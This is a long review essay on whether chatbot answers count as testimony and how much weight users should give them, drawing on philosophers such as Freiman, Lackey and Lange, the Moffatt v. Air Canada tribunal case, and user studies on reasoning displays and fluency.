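The last step goes too far. If the parrot is reliable, its squawk is a good reason to think that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady allow that a person can watch a machine over time, conclude that its outputs are reliable, and form beliefs based on them, provided she accepts that the responsibility is hers. A user who has tested a chatbot thoroughly can in effect vouch for it herself. The argument shows that a chatbot can't give her an assurance, but she may still have evidence that its answer is right.

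Few users have tested a chatbot thoroughly, though, so most depend on someone else having done so. Sparrow and Flenady think we overlook the testimony gap because we normally rely on other people in this way. When Nora believes her blood pressure monitor, she is really relying on the designers, manufacturers or regulators who vouched for it. Someone who vouches for a machine need not know how it works. It may be enough that they have watched it perform reliably and that their peers respect their judgement. But if the machine turns out to be wrong, they can't defend what they said just by citing the machine.

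### Whether the company can stand behind the answer

If a chatbot can't be held responsible for its answers, perhaps the company that runs it can. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for roughly C$800 each and applied for a partial refund. The airline refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

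Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, replied that this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he described as "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

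Rivers found that the airline had committed negligent misrepresentation. It owed Moffatt a duty of care, it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. He held that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Business Law Today points out that a tribunal made this decision, not a court. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI, and Moffatt consulted it some weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Perhaps nobody made the claim if software composed the sentence, but if an employee wrote it into a script, then a person at the airline made the claim and there was no testimony gap to fill. The tribunal's reasoning would be the same either way, so the case suggests how a company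 can be answerable for a statement that none of its staff made.

This fills part of the gap, because Moffatt, like Hinchman's hearer, had someone to complain to. But a company can be liable for a statement it didn't assert, just as a kettle manufacturer can be liable for a burn without asserting anything. The tribunal also required only reasonable care, so an airline that had tested its chatbot carefully might owe nothing for a rare false answer, whereas a person who tells you something false owes you an explanation even if she was careful.

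It seems fair to hold an airline to its chatbot's answers about fares, since the airline sets the fares and can check the answers. Sparrow and Flenady worry about cases where people have to answer for claims they never made and couldn't have checked. The developer of a general chatbot is closer to that position. Nobody at the company has read the answer to Nora's question about her painkiller, and the company may have no special knowledge of medicines.

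A developer can vouch for its chatbot as a whole. If it announces that the chatbot answers questions about medicines reliably, people at the company have made that claim, and Nora can hold them to it. She can infer from this general assurance that the particular answer is probably right. If the developer also warns that answers may be wrong and users should check them, it withdraws at least part of the assurance. Hinchman describes speakers doing something similar in conversation when they let a hearer pick up a claim but stop him from taking it as something they told him, so that he can't hold them to it.

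### An instrument reading or a new category

If nobody has told Nora anything, she may have read an instrument. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg distinguishes beliefs based on a speaker's testimony from beliefs based on an instrument's output. He observes that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or the way we used the program, not the computer. On this view, Nora's chatbot is an instrument, like her car's fuel gauge.

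Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, objects that philosophers' accounts of instruments don't suit a source that produces sentences. For a fuel gauge, these accounts focus on whether the fuel in the tank causes the needle to move and whether the driver can see the needle properly. They mostly leave out what a sentence claims and how much a user depends on other people.

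But Freiman doesn't think that chatbots give testimony either. He finds that philosophers generally expect a testifier to intend to tell someone something, to be someone others can judge as rational and responsible, and to be someone people can trust in the sense that leaves them open to betrayal. He therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs that come from a non-human source but are conveyed in ordinary language. He criticises theories of testimony as human-centred because they leave such beliefs out. Even so, he would rather add a category than extend testimony to machines, because extending it would probably mean revising the concepts of trust and knowledge too.

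Using language doesn't seem enough to distinguish chatbots from instruments. A pocket calculator answers in numerals, which are part of a language, and hardly anyone doubts that it is an instrument. The range of subjects a chatbot covers seems a more important difference. A fuel gauge measures one quantity, so a driver can learn how accurate it is by comparing it with the pump a few times. Someone who wants to treat a chatbot as an instrument would have to check its accuracy separately on each of countless subjects.

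Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, turns the proposal into a definition. An output is "AI-testimony" if it states a proposition or lets the hearer infer one, if an AI system generated it and an algorithm delivered it with no person directly involved, and if receiving it feels much like receiving testimony from a person. A defibrillator's recorded instruction to attach the pads doesn't qualify, because no AI system composed it. A text message from Freiman's brother doesn't qualify either, even when Freiman's phone reads it aloud, because his brother wrote it.

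Critics object to this category for different reasons. Weng Hong's *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (2026) accepts that AI can give testimony and argues that an in-between concept is unnecessary. Bell's master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), accepts that current AI systems aren't testifiers but objects that a new name doesn't help anyone decide when to rely on them. Bell also thinks the definition excludes cases it should include. For example, a student asks several language models for an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one and hands it in. The professor realises that AI wrote it but still learns something from it about Soviet media. Because a person chose the text, it may not count as AI-testimony. Freiman could probably revise the definition to include such cases, but that wouldn't answer Bell's first objection.

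### Make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, begins with the more basic problem that people plainly learn from a chatbot's output, even though that output is meaningless on the leading theories of what gives words their meaning. The program doesn't intend to communicate, doesn't follow conventions as speakers do, and may not be connected to the world in the way that lets a speaker's words refer to things.

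Mallory's solution is that users play a game of make-believe. A child playing with a doll treats it as a baby without believing it is one. Similarly, a user treats the text on the screen as a character's answers to her, and within the game those words have a meaning. Mallory applies this to ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw this as "powerful delusional thinking". Mallory thinks it more likely that she was like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and didn't want a colleague watching while she typed about her private life.

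People can learn about the real world from make-believe. If someone tells you to picture Italy as a boot with the town of Crotone on the arch, you learn roughly where Crotone is. Mallory thinks we engage in similar make-believe when we "ask" a calculator for a sum and it "answers". We learn the sum because the calculator's outputs reliably match correct arithmetic. A Ouija board can also supply words for a game, but nothing makes those words match the facts.

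Mallory argues that users must either believe they are dealing with an agent or make believe that they are. Mallory considers make-believe more plausible because it doesn't require mass delusion, but allows that some users really are deluded. A user may do neither, though. When Nora reads "Mind the step" on a sign, she doesn't have to imagine anybody speaking, and she could read the chatbot's answer the same way. Mallory also thinks that whether a chatbot deserves belief depends on its design, its training data and how far outsiders can examine it. Someone who regarded the chatbot as an instrument would ask about much the same things.

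### Treating it as a testifier only in a model

Bell suggests setting aside the question of what a chatbot is and treating it as a human testifier within a model, much as a scientist might use one system to learn about another. Each conclusion drawn from the comparison has to be justified separately. Following the philosopher Mary Hesse's work on analogy, Bell asks whether the AI system resembles a human source in certain respects, whether those respects account for the feature of interest in the human case, and whether any known difference between the two undermines the conclusion.

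If Nora has to decide which of two chatbots to believe, she can use Goldman's advice to novices, with some adjustment. Chatbots also have track records and biases, and a chatbot's record can be informative even though the chatbot lacks sincerity. But comparing chatbots with people doesn't help her decide whether to resent a chatbot for a false answer. Resenting a person makes sense because of that person's intentions and ability to answer for themselves, and a chatbot has no counterpart to these.

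An obvious comparison between human experts and AI systems can be misleading. Bell discusses work by Amber Ross, who adapts Hardwig's conditions for deferring to experts to AI systems whose workings nobody can explain. One condition is that the layperson has not done the expert's reasoning herself. A simple translation of this condition would let people defer to such a system on any task that no person or transparent program had performed, even if nobody had bothered to try and the answer would take only a minute to check. Bell proposes going back to the human case to find the feature that the comparison missed, then adding it.

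Bell concedes that the method helps least with questions whose answers depend on how a system is built, such as what training a language model needs before its outputs can justify belief. This seriously limits its value to anyone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot. But the method does explain how people can usefully talk about what a chatbot "told" them without supposing that it has a mind.

### Blame, betrayal and default trust

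Suppose the chatbot was wrong and Nora's two drugs do interact badly. If the pharmacist had told her they were safe, she could refer anyone who questioned her belief to the pharmacist, who would owe them a justification. If the chatbot's answer counts as an instrument reading, Nora has to defend her decision to rely on it, though the manufacturer may be at fault for a defective product. Freiman would spread responsibility for the false answer among the many people and institutions behind the chatbot, but he leaves open how. With so many people involved, the person closest to the harm may not have made the decision that led to it.

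Blame for a false belief is also separate from liability for its consequences. The tribunal could order Air Canada to pay without deciding whether Moffatt had received testimony in the philosophical sense. A court could likewise make a developer compensate Nora while most philosophers still denied that its chatbot had testified.

The answer also matters for betrayal. Karen Jones, who developed Baier's account of trust, holds that we can't take an attitude of trust towards machinery. On that view, the chatbot can disappoint Nora but can't betray her. The company could betray her, for example by assuring her that the chatbot was accurate about medicines when the company's own tests had shown otherwise.

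It would be rude for Nora to question the pharmacist's word for no good reason, and avoiding that rudeness is one ordinary reason for taking people at their word. If a chatbot doesn't invite trust, the reason doesn't apply, because Nora can't slight the chatbot by doubting it. She can ask for its source ten times, or check every answer against the leaflet in the box, without wronging anybody.

One argument for trusting by default also depends on an invitation to trust. Hinchman thinks that a hearer can gain a reason to believe a speaker without any evidence that the speaker is reliable, because the reason comes from understanding the speaker's invitation. If nobody has invited Nora to trust the answer, she can't get a reason that way. Non-reductionists might defend default trust on other grounds, but it doesn't usually extend to instruments. The philosopher Ernest Sosa, whose account Freiman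 discusses, holds that we may trust our senses by default but need some rational basis for accepting what an instrument indicates, which we usually build up by using the instrument.

Someone else can help Nora build that basis. Suppose her hospital tells patients that it has tested a chatbot on questions about medicines and stands by its answers. She may take the hospital's word for this, perhaps even by default, and so believe the chatbot. If she found the same chatbot through a search page, she would read the same answers, but no one would have vouched for them.

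### Responding as if someone had told you

These arguments are about what users are entitled to believe, not what they will do. Freiman, who denies that a chatbot can give testimony in the ordinary sense, reports that he changed his views on affirmative action after talking with ChatGPT about the effects of immigration. Companies can encourage users to respond as they would to a person, for instance by displaying the words as if someone were typing them. If Nora feels that someone has told her the drugs are safe, her feeling doesn't show that anyone has, and proving that nobody has wouldn't make it go away.

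Researchers can measure deference by counting how often people adopt a chatbot's wrong answers, without first settling whether those answers are testimony, instrument readings or lines in a game. But the count won't show how people regard the answers. One person might follow a chatbot because she has tested it on hundreds of similar questions, and another because doubting it feels impolite. They could adopt the same share of wrong answers, although only the first is treating the chatbot as an instrument. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask why they accepted the answers or watch what each does after discovering a mistake.

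## How much weight an AI's answer deserves against one's own judgement

Nora vaguely remembers a doctor warning her not to take some painkillers with her blood pressure tablets, but a chatbot has answered that her painkiller and her tablets are safe together. Suppose she has good reason to think it is more accurate about medicines than she is. On a total evidence view, she should weigh its answer together with her memory and everything else she knows. Other philosophers defend preemption, the view that an authority's word should replace her own reasons, so that her memory no longer counts.

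### The case for preemption

In a 2012 book, Linda Zagzebski applied an idea from the political philosopher Joseph Raz to belief. She thinks that an authority's belief gives you a reason to share it that replaces your other reasons. She gives the example of a driver at a red light. If the driver accepts the law's authority, she stops because the law requires it, without weighing that requirement against her hurry or her fear of a fine. She is still aware of these considerations but doesn't use them to decide. For Zagzebski, you may treat someone as an authority if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself.

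The main argument for preemption is that anything less leads to more mistakes. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls this the Track Record Argument. Raz imagines that you are deciding whether to sell some shares, and that a financial expert is right about such things more often than you are. You might form your own opinion first, then give hers some extra weight. When this leads you to agree with her, your error rate falls to hers, but when you still disagree, it stays as high as before. Raz concludes that you can match her record only by letting her judgement replace yours altogether.

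Suppose Nora and a chatbot each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions about medicines. Nora gets 70% right and the chatbot gets 90% right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning she is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the chatbot gets wrong. They will both be right on 630 questions and both wrong on 30. They will disagree on the other 340, and the chatbot will be right on 270 of those, or 79%. If Nora always follows the chatbot, she will make 100 mistakes instead of the 300 she would make alone. If she follows it in a random half of their disagreements, she will make 200.

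If the AI's accuracy is a and the user's is u, and their errors are independent, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree is a(1 − u) / [a(1 − u) + u(1 − a)]. This is more than 1/2 whenever a is greater than u.

Zagzebski concludes that once we have identified an expert, we should follow the expert's advice every time. She finds support in experiments where subjects predict whether a light will flash red or green. If it flashes green 75% of the time, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, which would make them right only 62.5% of the time if they spread those choices at random.

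### Better policies than always following

Lackey replies that Nora could always follow the chatbot without setting her own reasons aside, by weighing both and finding that its answer always outweighs hers. In the example, the chatbot's answer favours its side by 9 to 1, and her own opinion favours the other side by 7 to 3. Combined, these give odds of about 3.9 to 1 for the chatbot's answer, or the same 79% as before. She would therefore give the same 1,000 answers as someone who preempts.

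But she would hold them with different degrees of confidence. Someone who preempts should be 90% confident in every answer. Someone who weighs should be about 95% confident when she already agreed with the chatbot and 79% when she didn't. Weighing is more accurate and helps her decide which answers to check first.

Lackey also thinks we can do better than always following an authority. For example, we could follow the authority except when we are certain it is wrong. Suppose Nora feels certain about 200 of the 1,000 questions and is right on 190 of them, while the chatbot is right on 180. If she keeps her own answers to those 200 and follows the chatbot on the rest, she makes 90 mistakes instead of 100. The gain depends on how often she is right when she feels certain. If she were right on only 170 of the 200, she would make 110 mistakes with the same policy.

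Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, finds a different gap in the argument. Raz's investor must either sell or not sell, but someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. If Nora does so whenever she and the chatbot disagree, she ends up with 660 beliefs, 30 of them false. That is an error rate of about 4.5%, roughly half the chatbot's. However, she has given up 270 true beliefs to avoid 70 false ones, which is worthwhile only if a false belief is about four times as bad as a true one is good. That may well be so when the question is about a medicine she can easily do without, but it probably isn't in a pub quiz.

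Keren accepts that authorities can preempt our reasons, but thinks the track record argument is the wrong way to show it, because an adviser who is more reliable than you may still be unreliable. In one of his examples, Al is very likely to be wrong about a question, and Sue, a second-year student, is only slightly less likely to be. If Al believes Sue and someone asks how he knows, he can't answer that his other methods are even worse. Keren thinks Al would need grounds for believing that Sue has good reasons of her own.

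### Absurd claims and missing information

Preemption seems most objectionable when an authority asserts something absurd. In one of Lackey's examples, a churchgoer regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, she must set aside everything she knows about the men and women in her life. Zagzebski answers that the churchgoer can stop regarding him as an authority. If your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour, you should be more confident that this is too many than that your doctor is a good guide to your health.

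Lackey thinks this answer reintroduces weighing, because it has you compare what the authority asserts with what you already know. She adds that it won't help people in insular communities. If everyone around the churchgoer shares the pastor's assumptions, his claim may not seem absurd to her.

Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, answers the point about insular communities by requiring that an authority actually be better placed to get the truth. By that standard, the pastor was never an authority, though the churchgoer still has no way to discover this. Jäger's own objection to preemption is that authorities don't know everything their listeners know. He recounts how the philosopher Bocheński, as a trainee pilot, calculated that he should fly a certain route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him that 5,500 feet was enough, changed the route and set off in his plane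 without explaining. The instructor knew the journey by heart, but he may never have considered the trainee's reasons, which may have been good.

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a narrower version of preemption that accommodates such cases. He thinks an expert's judgement preempts laypeople's own reasons only within her subject. Even then, they must have no reason to think that they have relevant evidence she lacks, that she is relying on something outside her subject, or that the same evidence could reasonably lead to different conclusions. When these conditions hold, laypeople who add their own reasons will probably make their judgement worse, because they may count evidence twice or give weight to something the expert has rightly dismissed.

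Grundmann compares this to learning that a room has red lighting. Once you know about the lighting, you can't use an object's red appearance to judge its colour, however red it looks. The object still looks red, though, and he uses this to explain why an expert's claim can still seem absurd to you after you have set aside your reasons against it.

He thinks laypeople can still reject some absurd claims by using evidence from outside the expert's subject, such as disagreement from other experts or a contradiction within the claim. But he denies that seeming absurd is itself a good reason to reject a claim. Suppose a rope tied tightly around the equator were made 12 metres longer and lifted evenly. Most people guess that it would stand almost no distance off the ground, but it would stand about 1.9 metres off. Someone who rejected everything that struck her as obviously false would reject this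 correct answer too.

### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Zagzebski and her critics were mostly thinking of human authorities. On the usual account, an authority knows or understands much more than a novice, and many philosophers deny that a language model knows anything. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) describes Rico Hauswald's view that we must deny that language models are authorities, accept that they have something like beliefs, or revise our idea of an authority. Hauswald chooses to revise it.

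On Hauswald's functional account, you defer to a language model when you treat its output as a strong enough sign of the truth to adopt the belief it suggests. The output is a suitable sign if it is reliably related to the truth. You can therefore defer to a chatbot without supposing that it has a mind. Your own reasons are not part of this definition, so it leaves open whether the output should replace them or be weighed against them.

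Mizrahi objects that language models don't deserve the respect we owe to authorities, because they produce bullshit (as Magnus argued) and can't take responsibility for it (as Sparrow and Flenady argued). Hauswald can reply that only reliability matters on his account. But a good thermometer is reliable too, so his account doesn't show that chatbots are much like human experts. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) deny that accuracy makes an AI system an expert, and allow it at most a weak kind of authority in certain contexts.

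In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) thinks that some AI systems may qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities". He starts from Jäger's definition of an authority. It must be in a much better position than you on some subject, it must be able and prepared to help you because of that, and you must correctly believe this about it. Lange thinks some systems come close to meeting this definition because they are more reliable than their users in a narrow field and give them useful information. He sees no reason to exclude these systems if an authority doesn't need beliefs or an intention to communicate.

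He then asks whether users should let such a system's output replace their own reasons. The appeal is obvious, since a system that reads scans doesn't get tired and may be more accurate than any doctor. However, Lange thinks the objections to preemption are stronger for AI than for people:

- A system may have overlooked something the user knows, and its impressive record may lead her to assume that it has already taken her reasons into account.
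- AI systems can shape what people see and read in ways they don't notice, which makes it harder to escape a bad source. Lange also thinks AI systems give fewer signs of trouble than human experts, such as hesitation or a failure to follow the standards of their field.
- A doctor who sets aside her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis has given up her reasons and received none in return.

This last objection applies better to a program that labels scans than to a chatbot, which usually gives reasons for its answer. Those reasons may not reflect how it produced the answer, but a doctor can still check whether they are good. Lange's worry about a system's record applies to his own view as well as to preemption. If Nora wrongly believes that a chatbot is 99% accurate, weighing its answer against her own 70% will still leave her about 98% confident that it is right.

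Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which the AI's output contributes to a user's reasons instead of replacing them. In practice, he thinks she should defer to an artificial authority by default, but withhold or reconsider her deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the subject on which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
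- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- She has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Nora's memory of the doctor's warning gives her two reasons for caution. The doctor may be at least as reliable as the chatbot, and may have warned her because of a kidney problem that she didn't mention to the chatbot. She should therefore ring a pharmacist before taking the painkiller. The chatbot may also not have been validated on the subject of her question. Lange thinks few current systems meet his standard. Those that come closest do one job, such as reading a particular kind of medical image, and clinicians have tested them on it rigorously.

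He adds that weighing keeps human experts in practice, whereas specialists who always defer may lose the ability to notice when the system fails. Lackey makes the related point that people who ignored all other evidence while they believed in an authority will have little to rely on if they stop believing in it. A defender of preemption could answer that a doctor can keep making her own diagnoses while acting on the system's. She could, but she may soon stop if her own diagnoses never affect what she does.

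### When the user's own opinion should count

Whether Nora's opinion should count depends on how accurate the chatbot is on this kind of question, and on where her opinion came from. The table shows what happens on 1,000 questions in three cases. She is right 70% of the time in each case.

| | Chatbot 90% accurate, independent errors | Chatbot 60% accurate, independent errors | Chatbot 90% accurate, Nora's opinions came from it |
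|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | 420 | 675 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 120 | 75 |
| Only the chatbot right | 270 | 180 | 225 |
| Only Nora right | 70 | 280 | 25 |
| Chatbot right when they disagree | 79% | 39% | 90% |
| Chatbot right when they agree | 95% | 78% | 90% |

If the chatbot is only 60% accurate on this kind of question, Nora should keep her own answer when they disagree, because the chatbot is right in 39% of those cases. But its agreement still raises the chance that she is right from 70% to 78%.

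The last column shows what can happen when errors aren't independent. Nora asked the same chatbot the same questions last year and would get the same answers today. She has forgotten where her opinions came from. She remembers three in four of the answers correctly and has the rest backwards, so she is right 70% of the time. In this case the chatbot is 90% likely to be right whether or not she agrees with it, so her own opinion should make no difference to what she believes.

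If she had remembered all the chatbot's answers correctly, she would always agree with it, and both would be right 90% of the time. She could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation and become nearly 99% confident that their shared answer was right. She could make the same mistake if she had picked up her opinion from a friend or an article that relied on the chatbot.

Preemption is correct in the last column, because Nora's opinion only repeats the chatbot's answer with some mistakes added. But a total evidence view gives the same result, since evidence that adds nothing should get no weight. Jäger reports Katherine Dormandy's argument that an authority's belief and a reason of your own together support a claim better than the authority's belief alone. She requires that the two reasons be consistent and logically independent, and that neither make the other less likely.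 These conditions seem too weak, because Nora's memory satisfies them but adds no support to the answer it came from.

In the independent cases, Nora's opinion does carry information, and preemption would ignore it. Defenders of preemption can reply by narrowing the subject on which the chatbot is an authority. Suppose six in seven questions concern common medicines, on which the chatbot is 95% accurate, and the rest concern rare ones, on which it is 60% accurate. Its overall accuracy is then 90%. Defenders can treat it as an authority only on common medicines and let Nora use her own judgement on rare ones. If she is 70% accurate on rare medicines, she will make ten fewer mistakes in every 700 questions than if she always followed the chatbot.

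This reply is reasonable, but it can go too far. Jan Constantin and Grundmann discuss an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson looks on a clear night and sees nothing. They hold that the question is no longer within the astronomer's domain, because the layperson now has a method of answering it that is at least as good as hers. Jäger objects that she would also lose her authority if the layperson saw the comet, which is odd, because he would have just confirmed her prediction. If defenders of preemption exclude from an expert's domain every question on which a user's own evidence is worth something, they will never recommend a worse answer than a careful weigher would give. But someone has to judge which questions to exclude, and that looks much like weighing.

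Grundmann's version of preemption and Lange's total evidence view are therefore closer than their names suggest. Both let Nora use information that the authority hasn't considered and take account of disagreement among authorities. They differ about reasons the authority has already considered. Nora can often assume that a pharmacist who has seen her medical record has considered her kidney problem. She is less able to tell what a chatbot has considered, because its only information about her case may be the question she typed. This uncertainty favours the total evidence view as an account of what she should believe.

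In practice, though, a strong default of accepting the AI's answers may work better than weighing each one afresh. A user who makes an exception whenever an answer surprises her may reject many correct answers to catch a few wrong ones. How readily she should make exceptions depends on how well she can tell which answers are wrong.

Together, these arguments suggest that deference is warranted when a user has good reason to believe that the source is more accurate than she is on this kind of question, and accurate enough for what is at stake. She should also have no sign that it lacks important information that she has. This standard applies to the decision to defer, so someone may meet it and still form a false belief, or fail to meet it and form a true one by luck.

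### Moral questions

Nora's father wants to go on living alone, though he has fallen twice this year. She asks the chatbot whether it would be wrong to move him to a care home against his wishes, and it says yes. Many philosophers would be troubled if she simply accepted this, even if the chatbot were reliable on such questions. They would have similar concerns about Melanie, a historian who took an ethicist's word that eating meat is wrong.

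One reason is that deference doesn't give people understanding. Melanie may be right about meat, but she can't explain why, or work out whether the same reasons count against wearing leather. Jäger makes a similar argument against preemption, that good teachers want their pupils to see why an answer is right. Understanding seems especially important in morality, because we expect people to have reasons for how they treat one another. If Nora's father asks why she let him stay at home, he will want a reason that concerns him, not to be told that a chatbot advised it.

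It is also hard to know who is reliable about morality. Sarah McGrath, whose argument Lackey discusses, notes that experts are easiest to identify when we can independently check who is right. We can check a prediction about a comet by looking for it on the night, but we have no uncontroversial test of whether an ethicist is right about meat. Without such a test, Nora can't estimate how accurate the chatbot is on moral questions, so she can't calculate how much weight its answer deserves.

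However, deferring can seem wise when people have reason to distrust their own moral judgement. Lackey gives the example of someone who knows she is bad at recognising sexism and her colleague is good at it. If she weighs her colleague's word against her own impressions, those impressions may outweigh it, and sexism may also distort the weighing. Paulina Sliwa argues that someone who worries about her bias shouldn't expect further reflection to remove it, because reflection may help her rationalise away good advice. Nora may be in this position, because she is exhausted from looking after her father and her life would be easier if he moved.

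Defenders of moral deference can also answer the point about understanding. Someone who doesn't yet see why an act is wrong still has a reason not to do it if a reliable adviser warns her against it, and she can try to understand why it is wrong later. This seems right when delay would be harmful, but less persuasive as a way to settle most of one's moral views.

These arguments support deferring to someone whose moral judgement is better than one's own, so a user would need evidence that a chatbot's judgement is better. Lackey's example works because the person already knows that her colleague is good at recognising sexism. She might have learned this by realising, on reflection, that her colleague had been right about remarks she had missed. Nora could build a similar record for a chatbot, but that record would be weaker evidence if the model had learned from people who shared her prejudices.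 She and the chatbot might then agree because they were making the same mistake.

A chatbot can help with moral questions without being an authority on the answers. Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as whether abortion is wrong, from secondary questions about the arguments and how prominent thinkers assess them. People who disagree about abortion can still agree on which considerations matter most. Lackey thinks we should treat all experts as advisers and weigh what they say. She describes a hospital ethics consultant who helps families by explaining their options clearly and listening to their concerns, as well as by being right. Nora could ask the chatbot what she has overlooked. It might suggest that an alarm and a daily visit would make her father's house safe enough, or that he may be more afraid of losing his neighbours than of falling. She can check whether these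 things are true and then decide for herself how much they matter.

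## What leads users to treat a chatbot as an authority

A user has good reason to defer to a chatbot if she has evidence that it is more accurate than she is on the question. Most users have never looked for such evidence, and many follow the answers anyway. Researchers have therefore studied what else makes an answer seem authoritative, including how it is written and how much effort it takes to check.

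Lack and colleagues argue, without new data, that a user defers to a chatbot on a difficult question only if she thinks that it can reason and that it reasons better than she does. The second condition matters because we think nearly all adults can reason, but we would ask very few of them to calculate a drug dose or interpret a contract.

Fluent language may be enough to make a program seem to reason. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. People need little prompting to see a mind. In a classic experiment, people who watched an animation of moving triangles and circles described pursuit, fear and escape. Freire and colleagues think that users may likewise see a mind in a chatbot even when they know it is a program. Their paper is a conceptual review, so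 it doesn't show whether this impression leads users to accept more of a chatbot's answers.

The label "AI" may make people trust a source less, even though they associate AI with objectivity and computing power. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment in which 4,927 American adults saw search results on nine questions, from gun control to vaccine schedules. Participants trusted the same text less on average when they thought AI had generated it, though this was the only result whose significance changed in a further statistical check. Chatbots may therefore get their authority from something about their answers rather than from the label.

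### Visible reasoning

Many chatbots display some of the model's reasoning text, usually as a summary. This text often contains phrases a careful person might use, such as "upon reconsidering the evidence". Lack and colleagues worry that users will take it as a sign of real deliberation, though they don't claim that displaying it always increases deference.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested its effect on high school graduates who knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems themselves. Each person saw eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, and judged whether each answer was right. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups of 25 saw something different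 alongside the answers.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning text makes people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. Seeing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so that difference could easily be chance, as could the seven-point improvement from seeing both sides.

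Participants also rated whether what they saw helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Feeling that they understood was thus associated with more acceptance and worse judgement, but this result is observational, because participants weren't assigned to find the text helpful. The ratings were also a poor guide to how the AI had reached its answer. Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning only 57%, although a different model wrote the argument after the answer was given.

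Two other studies suggest that people's reactions depend on what they notice in the reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people flawed chains of reasoning and found that their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the conclusion. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display reasoning, some participants became more doubtful after seeing the model repeatedly check itself and hesitate, while most of the others said understanding the reasoning made them more confident. Developers might therefore make a model seem more authoritative just by leaving the hesitations out of a summary of its reasoning. Highlighted reasoning can help users recognise correct answers but can also make incorrect ones persuasive, according to research summarised in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026).

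### Fluency and stated confidence

Even without visible reasoning, a chatbot usually adds a paragraph supporting its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, then ran an experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They had help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

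| Theta's response | Participants who agreed when it was right | Participants who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With an explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The right-hand column gives the follow rate on wrong answers, out of 308 in each row. These rates overstate deference because Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half of an earlier group had answered correctly, so many participants would have chosen the wrong answer without Theta. The differences between the rows are more informative. Adding an explanation raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by about five when it was wrong.

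Kim and colleagues suggest that people who lack time or background knowledge judge an explanation by surface qualities such as fluency. This is plausible, but the experiment compared fluent explanations with no explanation at all. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to give people the same explanation in polished and clumsy versions.

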